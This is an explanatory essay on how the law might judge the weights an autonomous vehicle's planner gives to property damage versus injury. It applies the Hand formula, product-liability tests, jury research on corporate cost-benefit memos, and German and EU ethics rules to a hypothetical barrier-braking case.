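Economists apply that comparison to each additional unit of precaution. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's axiom that accident law exists mainly to reduce the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. That sum falls as long as the next unit of precaution prevents more loss than it costs, and rises once it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a barge owner can hire a bargee for one, two or three shifts.

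| Shift | Cost of the bargee | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Day | $100 | $300 |
| Evening | $100 | $120 |
| Night | $100 | $40 |

All three shifts together cost $300 and prevent $460 of loss, so they pass the test as a group. But the night shift costs $100 and prevents only $40 of loss, so an owner who leaves it out is not negligent. Many driving precautions come in similar units. A planner that already slows to 20 mph beside parked cars should slow to 19 only if the further reduction in harm is worth more than the extra delay.

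### The formula at the barrier

The barrier example has only two options, so one comparison is enough. The precaution against injury is hitting the barrier, so B is $5,000. PL is the expected cost of braking. The last row uses lower values for injuries, which are explained below.

| | Car behind | Motorcycle behind |
|---|---|---|
| B | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| PL with values based on the VSL | $517 (not negligent to brake) | $6,158 (negligent to brake) |
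| PL with illustrative court damages | $180 (not negligent to brake) | $1,630 (not negligent to brake) |

With the VSL-based values, the formula gives the same result as the weighted sum in both cases, because a planner that minimises expected cost takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The motorcycle result depends on whether L measures the damages a court would award or what people would pay to avoid the injury. Damages typically cover medical bills, lost earnings and pain, and may be well below what people would pay. If awards average $15,000 for a minor injury, $100,000 for a moderate one and $500,000 for a serious one, braking in front of the motorcycle has an expected cost of $1,630 and is no longer negligent. The result reverses once awards fall below about 81% of the VSL-based values.

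The VSL-based values are the better choice for setting a weight. Casey points out that the formula is supposed to reflect a decision's actual costs to society, while a profit-maximising company will count only the costs it expects to pay. In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road, and the car must either hit them or swerve so hard that it overturns and injures its one passenger. If the company has to pay for all harm, swerving is cheaper. If the teenagers' own carelessness bars their claims, hitting them is cheaper, although morally nothing has changed. The same incentive exists at the barrier, because courts usually blame the driver behind in a rear-end collision. The company might therefore put its expected payout near zero and have the car brake regardless of what was following.

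Doubts about B matter less. Most of the $5,000 is probably damage to the company's own car, and a jury may dislike putting a stranger at risk to save a bumper. But with a car behind, only a very steep discount on B would make braking negligent. If a court gave the owner's car no weight, nearly any risk to the driver behind would exceed B, and the result would be close to strict priority for safety.

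Insurance can also distort B, which should include the full $5,000 cost of hitting the barrier even when the insurer pays most of it. An owner who counted only a $500 deductible would conclude that the car should hit the barrier, because $500 is slightly less than the $517 of expected harm from braking. B should also include the cost of any traffic delay. Counting all these costs could make braking in front of the motorcycle reasonable again.

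### Emergencies and animals

Jurors in an ordinary negligence case don't usually work through the formula. They decide what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and Lawfare notes that a breach of a traffic-safety law can be enough to prove negligence. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) quotes California's standard jury instruction, which requires drivers to use reasonable care, keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and control their speed, but doesn't mention probabilities or costs.

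The decisions that D'Amato and colleagues collect show how courts treat cases like the barrier. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), Texas's highest criminal court wrote that a driver may leave the lane if that is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. Florida law presumes that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent, but under *Tozier v. Jarvis* (1985) an unexpected stop by the vehicle in front can rebut the presumption. A robotaxi company therefore can't assume that the driver behind will always take the blame for a hard stop.

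A human driver who brakes for a barrier can also plead sudden emergency. Under this doctrine, when someone faces an immediate danger they did not create and has no time to think, courts judge them by what a reasonable person would do in the same emergency. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), a New York court excused a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape an armed robber, although the cab then hit a mother and her two children.

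The emergency excuse fits software poorly. A barrier may appear suddenly, but the company chose the weights months earlier and could test them in simulation. The company might still plead an emergency if its engineers could not reasonably have foreseen the event, but fallen barriers and stray cats are foreseeable.

Verdicts in cases involving animals can depart far from the Hand formula's arithmetic. In *Parkinson v. Liverpool Corporation* (1950), the English Court of Appeal held that a bus driver who braked sharply for a dog, injuring a passenger, was not negligent. In 2014, however, a Quebec jury convicted Emma Czornobaj of criminal negligence causing death. She had stopped in a highway lane to help some ducklings, and a motorcyclist and his daughter died when they hit her car. The two outcomes are compatible because stopping and getting out is more dangerous than braking hard for a moment.

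For a cat, the burden B is whatever is lost by not braking, so the court's verdict, like the planner's choice, depends on whether the cat is valued at its market price or at its value to an owner. The formula does not settle how much the cat should count.

### The weight as a product design

An injured rider could also sue the manufacturer over a defective product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. Courts commonly decide this with a risk-utility test, weighing the alternative's added safety against its cost and drawbacks. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the test to a robotaxi whose software responded badly to a pedestrian under the car. It argues that courts should examine the developer's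 design choices instead of the vehicle's inscrutable "choice" after the collision.

In a claim about the barrier, the court would review the weight as the design. The rider would have to propose a better weight, and the court would compare the two across every situation the fleet meets. Suppose the fleet from the earlier example, which meets 10,000 barriers with a car behind and 1,000 with a motorcycle behind, has a planner that always brakes.

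| Alternative design | Added cost of hitting barriers | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier only when a motorcycle is behind | $5 million | $6.2 million |
| Always hit the barrier | $55 million | $11.3 million |

On these figures, the first alternative passes the test and the second fails. A rider could therefore win by arguing that the planner should treat motorcycles differently, but would lose by arguing that the car should never brake hard for a barrier. The manufacturer could reply that recognising motorcycles also costs money. If it cost more than about $1.2 million, its benefit in barrier cases alone would not justify it, but it would also reduce injuries whenever the car had to brake hard.

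Recent American design cases concern missing or defective equipment. In *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks* (2025), a California appeal court let a jury hear claims that a heavy truck should have had optional collision-avoidance technology, according to Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025). In *Berkowski v. Honda* (2025), which CLM describes, a New Jersey appeal court ruled for the carmaker over a car that lacked lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance, which were standard on more expensive versions of the same model. Neither court had to decide whether a company had assigned the wrong value to an injury.

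### Critics of cost-benefit balancing

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, attributes the formula to "some scholars" and notes that others dispute it. Richard Wright, a prominent critic, argues that judges seldom decide cases by the formula and that even Hand made little use of it. Wright and others also object on principle that it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, which is much the same as Hansson's objection to expected cost. On this view, a precaution against serious injury may be compulsory even when it costs the company more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

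The tort scholar Gregory Keating has long held a view of this kind, based on what free and equal people could justify to one another. *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?* (Puro, 2026) quotes his more recent observation that people do "not share with [autonomous vehicles] membership in a moral community". If so, the company has to justify the risk to the rider, and can't rely on the planner's calculation alone.

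Defenders of the formula can reply that some balancing is unavoidable in traffic. Hand's own opinion also supports a looser reading than the economists'. He counted the bargee's freedom to go ashore as part of the burden, remarking that the barge must not become the man's "prison", and was willing to let custom decide whether the bargee had to be aboard at night. On this reading, the formula lists what a court should consider but doesn't set the relative weights, so it would be little help to an engineer who needs a number.

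### Gross disproportion in Britain

British safety law keeps the comparison but tilts it toward safety. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the main British criterion as risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained what is reasonably practicable in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), after a miner died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In symbols, the precaution is compulsory if

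B < k × PL

where k is greater than 1. With a car behind, B is about 9.7 times PL, so the autonomous vehicle should brake if k is below 9.7 and hit the barrier if k is higher. (The factor is lower than the eleven or so by which the injury values alone would have to rise, because k also multiplies the collision damage.) With the motorcycle behind, the vehicle should hit the barrier at any value of k. Even with the illustrative court damages, it should do so once k exceeds about 3.1.

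British law doesn't set a value for k. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, suggested a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The two factors give opposite answers in the case of the barrier with a car behind. The risk to that driver is low, which points to a factor of 2 and therefore to braking. A company that used this approach would still have to justify its factor, but it could state openly how far it favours safety over money instead of hiding the preference in an inflated injury value.

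### The duty-of-care approach of Gerdes and Ford

J. Christian Gerdes, who had earlier ranked collisions with Thornton, worked with engineers at Ford on an approach that avoids calculating total harm. In that work, D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a social contract whose terms already exist in traffic codes, jury instructions and court decisions. In order of priority, the car must keep its duty of care to every road user, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. It may break a traffic rule if that is the only way to avoid an imminent collision, but it may never resolve a conflict with one person by breaching its duty to another.

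The planner applies this using three zones around the car. The outermost is the comfort zone, where anything that enters may force the car to brake or steer unpleasantly. The middle one, the duty-of-care zone, marks the smallest acceptable distance to another road user or object, which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user or object. The innermost is the collision zone, with a radius near zero. Anything that enters the duty-of-care zone, or is about to, is an "imminent hazard". The car may do anything physically possible to avoid that hazard, except bring anyone else into the duty-of-care zone.

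Suppose a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road and the car can't stop in time. The car may cross the double yellow line if the other lane is empty. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car has to stay in its lane and brake as hard as possible, even if hitting that vehicle would do less harm.

At the barrier, the approach seems to favour braking if the vehicle behind has kept a proper distance. D'Amato and colleagues let the planner assume that others will act reasonably, and a reasonable driver leaves enough room to stop. A motorcyclist who is already too close has arguably breached the duty first, which would let the car brake. This case is harder, though, because the barrier is the hazard and a hard stop would draw the rider into the collision, which the approach forbids. Neither the $5,000 nor the 2% affects the answer.

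In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes defends leaving such numbers out. Nobody can predict how each road user will act or what an impact will do, and a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability. People who follow the rules would also know that the car won't sacrifice them for a better total, which is an advantage over a weighted sum. The approach suits emergencies in which a car might strike a bystander.

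The duty-of-care approach is less complete than D'Amato and colleagues suggest when they write that it requires no "endless philosophical debate". Somebody has to set the size of the duty-of-care zone, which means trading safety against mobility because, as they acknowledge, too large a zone slows traffic and can rule out useful evasive moves. Where a traffic rule is vague, they also allow manoeuvres that help mobility without "unreasonable risk", and deciding what is unreasonable brings back the balancing that the approach was meant to avoid. When the approach tests whether breaking a rule is justified, it counts any collision as harm, whatever the severity, so it can't distinguish a dented barrier from a broken leg.

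### Holding a computer driver to a standard of care

Negligence law applies to people's conduct, but an autonomous vehicle has no human driver. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) therefore propose a legal fiction, the "computer driver". Under Koopman and Widen's rule in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the computer driver is negligent whenever it shows less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer is responsible for that negligence.

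This standard could be more lenient than the Hand formula in the barrier case. Many attentive people would brake for a barrier without checking the mirror, and a jury might forgive them for missing the motorcycle. An autonomous vehicle with rear-facing sensors would have had the information to do better. The rule requires more of the car if "similar circumstances" includes its better view.

Koopman and Widen are stricter about safety records, arguing in their 2024 paper that a fleet's overall safety cannot excuse a negligent act, since a person who saves a thousand lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". They also warn against relying on blame, because a robotaxi fleet that brakes for no visible reason could have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers without a court ever finding it at fault. They would therefore have companies report all crashes as well as those for which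 their cars were to blame.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would instead judge an AI by its overall record. The AI would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of thing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this benchmark as a "weighted average of harm". Suppose humans cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI systems average 1. If humans drive 90% of the miles, the benchmark is 3.7, and a system that causes 2 is reasonable. Once AI systems drive 90% of the miles, the benchmark drops to 1.3 and the same system is negligent.

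Diamantis's test rewards companies for making roads safer, but the result depends on how broadly a court defines the activity. If the activity were driving, Waymo's fleet would easily pass because of its low rate of injury-causing crashes. The fleet might fail if the court considered only hard braking with a motorcycle close behind, though few courts would have enough data to tell. Under the broad definition, the rider would have no negligence claim, however badly the company had set the weight its cars give to a rider's risk of injury when braking.

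Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), think existing law can handle many of these cases because a plaintiff can show that the company's conduct was unreasonable or its design defective without reconstructing how the software reached its decision. They expect different uses of AI to need different rules. The law is unsettled. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, some courts have imposed strict liability, under which a company pays without being at fault, but legislatures have adopted neither strict liability nor a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

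Private technical standards may fill part of the gap. Avraham (2026), in *Private Standards as Swords and Shields for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises Gary Marchant's argument that these standards will quietly become the baseline for reasonable care in practice. Koopman and Widen note that the main safety standards require companies to analyse hazards and reduce risks but do not prescribe a particular technology. A company could follow that process carefully and still have to decide for itself how much property damage to accept to spare someone an injury.

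## How juries and judges react to written cost-benefit weights

A company that tests its weights with the Hand formula will have a record of how heavily it weighed property damage against injury. If its vehicle later brakes for a barrier and a motorcyclist gets hurt, the rider's lawyer can demand that record and show it to a jury. Negligence law encourages companies to balance costs against risks, but jurors may take the balancing as proof of callousness. They may then award punitive damages on top of compensation.

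Hindsight makes this more likely. Engineers compare $49.2 million of damage with 44 injuries over 10,000 barriers, while a jury sees one injured person and a $5,000 repair the company wanted to avoid. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed in an escalator case that the injured passenger comes to court "as a person, not a probability" (quoted in Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*).

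### What Ford calculated in the Pinto memo

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 a vehicle rear-ended a Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $3.5 million.

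Ford wrote the cost-benefit memo now associated with the Pinto because NHTSA was considering a new safety rule, according to Viscusi, who draws on an article by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz. The memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks, roughly a year's sales for the whole American industry. Viscusi's account corrects part of the popular story, in which Ford worked out that compensating burned Pinto owners would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel tank.

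| Item in the memo | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.6 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits would have exceeded the cost if Ford had valued a death at more than about $690,000. Viscusi traces the $200,000 it used to typical court awards, which mostly replace lost income and fall far short of the value of a statistical life (VSL). NHTSA's estimate of the cost of a traffic death was then also about $200,000, but matching an official figure did not protect Ford's reputation.

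The Pinto verdict is weak evidence that juries punish companies for writing down a trade-off, because the memo concerned a different kind of crash. In a later and more relevant Ford case, *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (1984), the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages after a passenger died in a fire. An internal document had recommended delaying fuel-system safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. But that document weighed safety against Ford's profits, which is harder to defend than weighing it against costs to society.

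The largest award was against General Motors (GM). In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. At a 1999 trial over six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, the plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. Marchant and Bazzi write in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that there is no evidence GM ever used Ivey's memo to make a decision. One juror complained that GM saw people as numbers. Ivey's value for a death was also too low. Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) that economists accepted by then, about $7 million, Viscusi calculates a benefit of $77 a car, well above the $8.59 cost, so GM should have moved the tank.

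### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi also tested whether better numbers would have helped. The first experiment, described in *Corporate risk analysis*, had 489 jury-eligible participants, and a follow-up had 206. Each participant read one version of a case in which a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing a vehicle's electrical system. The change would have cost $400 per vehicle and $40 million in total, or $4 million per death prevented. The company had not made the change, and courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

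| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $800,000, the amount of the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $3 million, NHTSA's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
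| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that placed the highest value on a life, $3 million, received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that this figure acted as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to push the company toward more safety felt they had to exceed it. Marchant and Bazzi write that a cost-benefit analysis also made jurors more likely to award punitive damages, but in Viscusi's 2015 account the analysis only increased the size of the awards.

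The jurors had some reason to blame the company. At $3 million per death, ten deaths count for $30 million, so the company could justify refusing to spend $40 million on the change. At $7 million per death, which Viscusi treats as the better estimate for those years, they count for $70 million, and the company should have made the change. But this doesn't explain why jurors awarded more when the company used a higher value.

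Participants also read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate, and a judge can then reduce the award. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Pinto. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised related research by Hastie and Viscusi as a basis for changing the law.

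The result in the last row is the most useful for a developer. In that version, the company told jurors that earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. The median returned to the level for no analysis. However, only about a hundred people read that version, so the drop from 85% to 76% could be due to chance. Explanation also has limits, since Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors could not or would not follow model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards.

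### Judges and driverless taxis

Judges may handle such evidence better than jurors. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk. But judges may be harsher on an autonomous vehicle than on a human driver.

For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. In every case, a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building misled either a human driver or the sensors of a fully autonomous vehicle. The judges who read about the autonomous taxi also read that autonomous and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

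In the first experiment, with 531 judges, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, judges assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it was autonomous and 43% when a person drove it. Under the law in these judges' states, the pedestrian would recover nothing if she bore more than half of the fault. In the autonomous version, 67% of the judges would have awarded her some compensation, compared with 51% in the human version. Judges also showed gender bias in the states where the human driver had a name, assigning an average of 39% of the fault to "Brad" but 47% to "Bonnie", close to the autonomous taxi's share.

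In the second experiment, the taxi company had accepted full liability for hitting someone in a crosswalk, so the 436 judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering from a concussion and a strained neck and back.

| Award | Autonomous taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges awarding nothing | 6% | 13% |
| Judges awarding $1 million or more | 13% | 9% |

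The medians are identical, so a typical judge did not clearly award more for the same injury. The awards differed at the extremes, and in a statistical test of all the awards, the difference was larger than chance would explain. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information.

Assigning more fault to the software may be reasonable, because an engineering team had months to test for glare, while a driver can be dazzled for a moment. Awarding more for the same concussion is harder to justify. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges may have imagined the autonomous vehicle hitting at a higher speed, because human drivers often brake at the last moment, or may have wanted to punish the company. Neither experiment included a cost-benefit document, so the results show how judges might treat an autonomous vehicle when no such document is in evidence.

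### What else may sway a jury

Marchant and Bazzi expect jurors to be more lenient if autonomous vehicles clearly crash less often than human drivers, if the company followed credible technical standards, and if it corrects the whole fleet after one accident. They also cite a study in which people judged two chemical companies equally reckless when one had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000. They think this habit of ignoring the number of trips will help a safe fleet, because it will have few accidents. It could just as easily hurt a very large fleet, which will have many crashes over hundreds of millions of miles even if its crash rate is low.

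Jurors are likely to be harsher when the technology is unfamiliar, when they judge in hindsight, and when they see evidence that a company weighed costs against benefits. Promises of safety are likely to have the same effect, because people react more strongly when something that was supposed to protect them causes the harm. A robotaxi company depends on its safety record to win customers, but a jury may hold its advertising against it if it promotes that record too boldly.

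The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* fits that last concern better than the Pinto story. On August 1, 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million after a Model S hit a woman and her boyfriend standing beside a parked car, killing her and seriously injuring him. The Tesla was using Autopilot, which requires an attentive driver, so it was not an autonomous vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and the jury gave him 67% of the blame. Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the other $200 million was punitive damages.

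According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that the car had failed to recognise the parked vehicle and brake. The account mentions no cost-benefit document. The case therefore shows that a jury will punish a carmaker heavily without such a document, but it doesn't show how a jury would react to written cost-benefit weights.

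Settlements have kept other cases from juries. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to reduce erratic driving. That is close to the choice in the barrier example, since Uber had decided how to balance unnecessary stops against missed ones. Uber settled with her relatives within days. GM also settled with a motorcyclist who hit one of its Cruise test cars in San Francisco, although the police had blamed the rider.

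### Whether companies should leave weights unwritten

GM's history is a reason for companies to write their weights down, even though a lawyer reading Viscusi's results might advise them never to. A GM memo told staff to avoid words and phrases such as "defect", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast" in reports. In 2014 the company paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch. Viscusi thinks earlier verdicts probably encouraged this culture, but concedes that nobody has shown that they did.

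A simple calculation would have favoured a recall. GM estimated the cost of a recall at $100 million. It acknowledged 13 deaths, and preventing them would have been worth $118 million at the value of a statistical life then in use. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would have raised the benefit to $455 million.

In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of participants wanted punitive damages even when the carmaker had done no cost-benefit analysis, though the median award was smaller. The rider's lawyer could still give the jury a dollar figure for an injury if the weights were unwritten, because an expert can estimate them by testing the planner in a simulator. The company would then have no record of why it had accepted the risk.

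Hiding an analysis is worse for a company than not having one. Marchant and Bazzi call concealment perhaps the greatest risk factor for punitive damages. They cite a $289 million verdict against Monsanto, of which $250 million was punitive, after lawyers argued that the company had hidden evidence that its weedkiller caused cancer. They also cite research that lists too little safety testing or monitoring among the most common reasons for such awards. A company that avoided examining its weights so that it had nothing to disclose would invite the accusation that it had done too little testing or monitoring.

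The safer course is to write the analysis for a reader who may be a juror. It should include cases in which safety outweighed property damage, such as a decision to hit the barrier when a motorcycle is behind. It should also use plain words. In *Stubblefield*, the court cited a Ford document that called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". A juror may read that word as "trivial", although economists use it to mean "additional".

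The law professor Bryant Walker Smith's *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017) discusses cost-benefit analysis in automated driving and other systems where software controls machinery. The Pinto case is closer to the barrier case than the trolley problem is, because in the Pinto and barrier cases a company decides in advance how much to spend on reducing a risk to people it can't yet identify.

### Official values and legal protection

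Using the government's VSL would make an analysis more accurate, but the $10 million median suggests that this would not be enough to protect the company. Viscusi therefore proposes a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies which meet set conditions. A company that followed federal methods and used the U.S. Department of Transportation's VSL could show the jury an analysis in which a safety measure had failed the cost-benefit test, but the plaintiff could not introduce that analysis separately. The company would lose this protection if the measure had passed the test and the company had rejected it anyway.

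In the barrier example, this would protect a company whose vehicle braked with a car behind it, but not one whose vehicle braked with a motorcycle behind it, because the company's own analysis would then favour hitting the barrier.

Viscusi also suggests a stronger version, in which companies would submit their analyses to the department for approval and could use that approval as a defence against negligence claims. Some existing law already gives weight to government approval. Arizona bars punitive damages for products that match the terms of a government approval. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Miles* (2004), a Texas appeal court overturned a punitive award partly because NHTSA had found that kind of seat-belt part acceptable. In most states, though, meeting a federal standard gives a manufacturer only partial protection.

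A safe harbour would encourage companies to study their weights, but an injured rider might never see the analysis behind the decision to brake. Even with an official value of a statistical life (VSL), a company could still choose probabilities that suit it. When a motorcycle is following the car, entering a 0.2% chance of a collision instead of 2% would cut the expected cost of braking from $6,158 to $616, and a policy of always braking would pass the test. Before granting protection, the department would have to check the crash data as well as the VSL, then check again as the fleet's own collisions accumulated.

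## What regulators require and what they leave open

A company will find little official support for the weights it gives to different harms. The main laws, official reports and technical standards on automated driving, only some of which are binding, rank certain kinds of harm and compare vehicles with human drivers. None states how much property damage would justify a 1-in-250 chance of a minor injury.

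### The German ethics commission

The most direct official rule comes from Germany, where the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 advisory rules in June 2017 at the transport minister's request. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 7 covers hazardous situations that can't be avoided despite every technical precaution. It gives human life top priority and requires designers, as far as is technically feasible, to program vehicles "to accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this can prevent personal injury.

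The commission had doubts about its own rule because damaging property could indirectly hurt people, for example by causing an oil spill from a road tanker or cutting off a city's electricity. It observed that a planner can't reliably minimise injuries unless it also estimates those that property damage may cause. The commission adopted the rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it seemed likely to reduce accidents in most cases.

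Rule 7 groups animals with property, but a later passage separates them. The commission wrote that because animals can suffer, "highly developed" animals should always come before simple, calculable property damage, as long as personal injury can be ruled out. It set no upper limit on the damage. An empty autonomous vehicle on an empty road would therefore have to hit the $5,000 barrier, or an empty parked car worth $400,000, to spare a cat. The commission did not define "highly developed", so a designer would still have to decide whether the term covers squirrels and frogs.

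### The German law of 2021

Germany's autonomous driving law, in force since July 2021, turned part of this advice into a legal duty. Under the wording in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill of March 2021, a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

1. It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
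2. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of how important those interests are, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
3. If danger to human life is unavoidable whatever the vehicle does, it does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

The second duty is narrower than rule 7 because it gives the top rank only to life, while the commission also put every personal injury above property. A minor injury such as a sore neck does not threaten life, so the law only requires the system to consider the importance of the person's health and of the property. The official reasons for the bill cite rule 7 and the constitutional right to life and physical integrity. A court could use these reasons to read the commission's full ranking into the law, but the wording does not require that ranking.

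The second duty also applies only when some harm is unavoidable. At the barrier, braking has a 98% chance of causing no injury or damage. A company could argue that only the first duty applies, and that duty does not distinguish between property damage and injury.

The government chose general wording because it believed that no list of individual dilemmas could be complete and that a general rule was a better framework for programmers. The manufacturer must formally declare that its vehicle meets the requirements before the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit. An ordinance in force since July 2022, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, covers those permits, the approval of operating areas and market surveillance.

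According to the bill's reasons, stopping can be dangerous. When a fault occurs, the vehicle must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, but depending on the traffic and the seriousness of the fault, it should stop at the next opportunity instead of making an emergency stop. This guidance covers faults, not obstacles, but the danger of being hit from behind is the same.

### Two readings of the German rule

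Rule 7 does not specify how likely an injury must be before the vehicle has to allow property damage to prevent it. The rule could be read as covering only foreseeable injuries, meaning those that can be expected if the vehicle protects the property, or as covering any chance of injury.

| Situation | Chance of injury if the car brakes hard | Only foreseeable injury counts | Any chance of injury counts |
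|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier ahead, car behind | 0.44% | Brake | Hit the barrier |
| Barrier ahead, motorcycle behind | 1.6% | Brake, unless 1.6% is enough to be foreseeable | Hit the barrier |
| Cat ahead, car behind | 0.44% | Brake | Do not brake hard |
| Cat ahead, nobody behind or on board | none | Brake | Brake |

Parts of the commission's report support each reading. It calls the priority of human life "unconditional" and says property damage is always preferable to personal injury, which favours the stricter reading. The passage on animals also favours it, since nobody can rule out injury when a car is following. But the sentence on property damage covers only consequences that can be estimated, and Rule 3 accepts risks that technology cannot remove, as long as automated driving reduces harm overall. When discussing whether people may override the automation, the commission added that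 no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom.

On the stricter reading, avoiding injury always comes first. When another car is following, this rule would add about $1.1 million of damage at the barrier for each injury it prevented, and most of those injuries would be minor. Applying the rule only to threats to life, as the law's wording suggests, would hardly help, because almost any collision between vehicles carries a tiny chance of death.

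The looser reading fits the report as a whole better, but it would amount to the stricter one if regulators judged foreseeability across a fleet. An injury is unlikely in a single stop at the barrier, but 44 injuries in 10,000 stops are foreseeable, and the company sets the planner's behaviour for the whole fleet. German law is also aimed mainly at fleets. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) point out in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the law's duties fall chiefly on the vehicle's keeper and that a private person could hardly fulfil them.

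Judging each stop separately avoids this, but someone then has to decide how probable an injury must be to count as foreseeable. If the threshold is 1%, the vehicle would brake when a car is behind it and hit the barrier when a motorcycle is behind it, as it would under the weighted sum in dollars. If the threshold is 50%, it would brake in both cases. The looser reading is therefore a risk limit, and neither the commission nor the law set its level.

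The commission did discuss probability in another context, where it thought that programming a vehicle to prefer property damage to injury, and injury to death, could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. Hard braking to protect a robotaxi's bumper would be difficult to justify by a similar test, because it saves the owner money by putting the drivers behind at risk.

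### Comparisons with human drivers in Europe and Britain

Under the German commission's Rule 2, automated driving should be licensed only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has since made this its main test of acceptable safety. Later European rules also start by comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. This comparison sets a standard for a vehicle's overall risk but not for any particular choice.

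The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by an expert group, goes further and makes 20 non-binding recommendations. The first, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, is that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls. The fifth is that vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. Under the sixth, a vehicle's behaviour in an unavoidable crash is acceptable if it results from how the vehicle continuously distributes risk in ordinary driving, and if that distribution improves safety and equality among road users.

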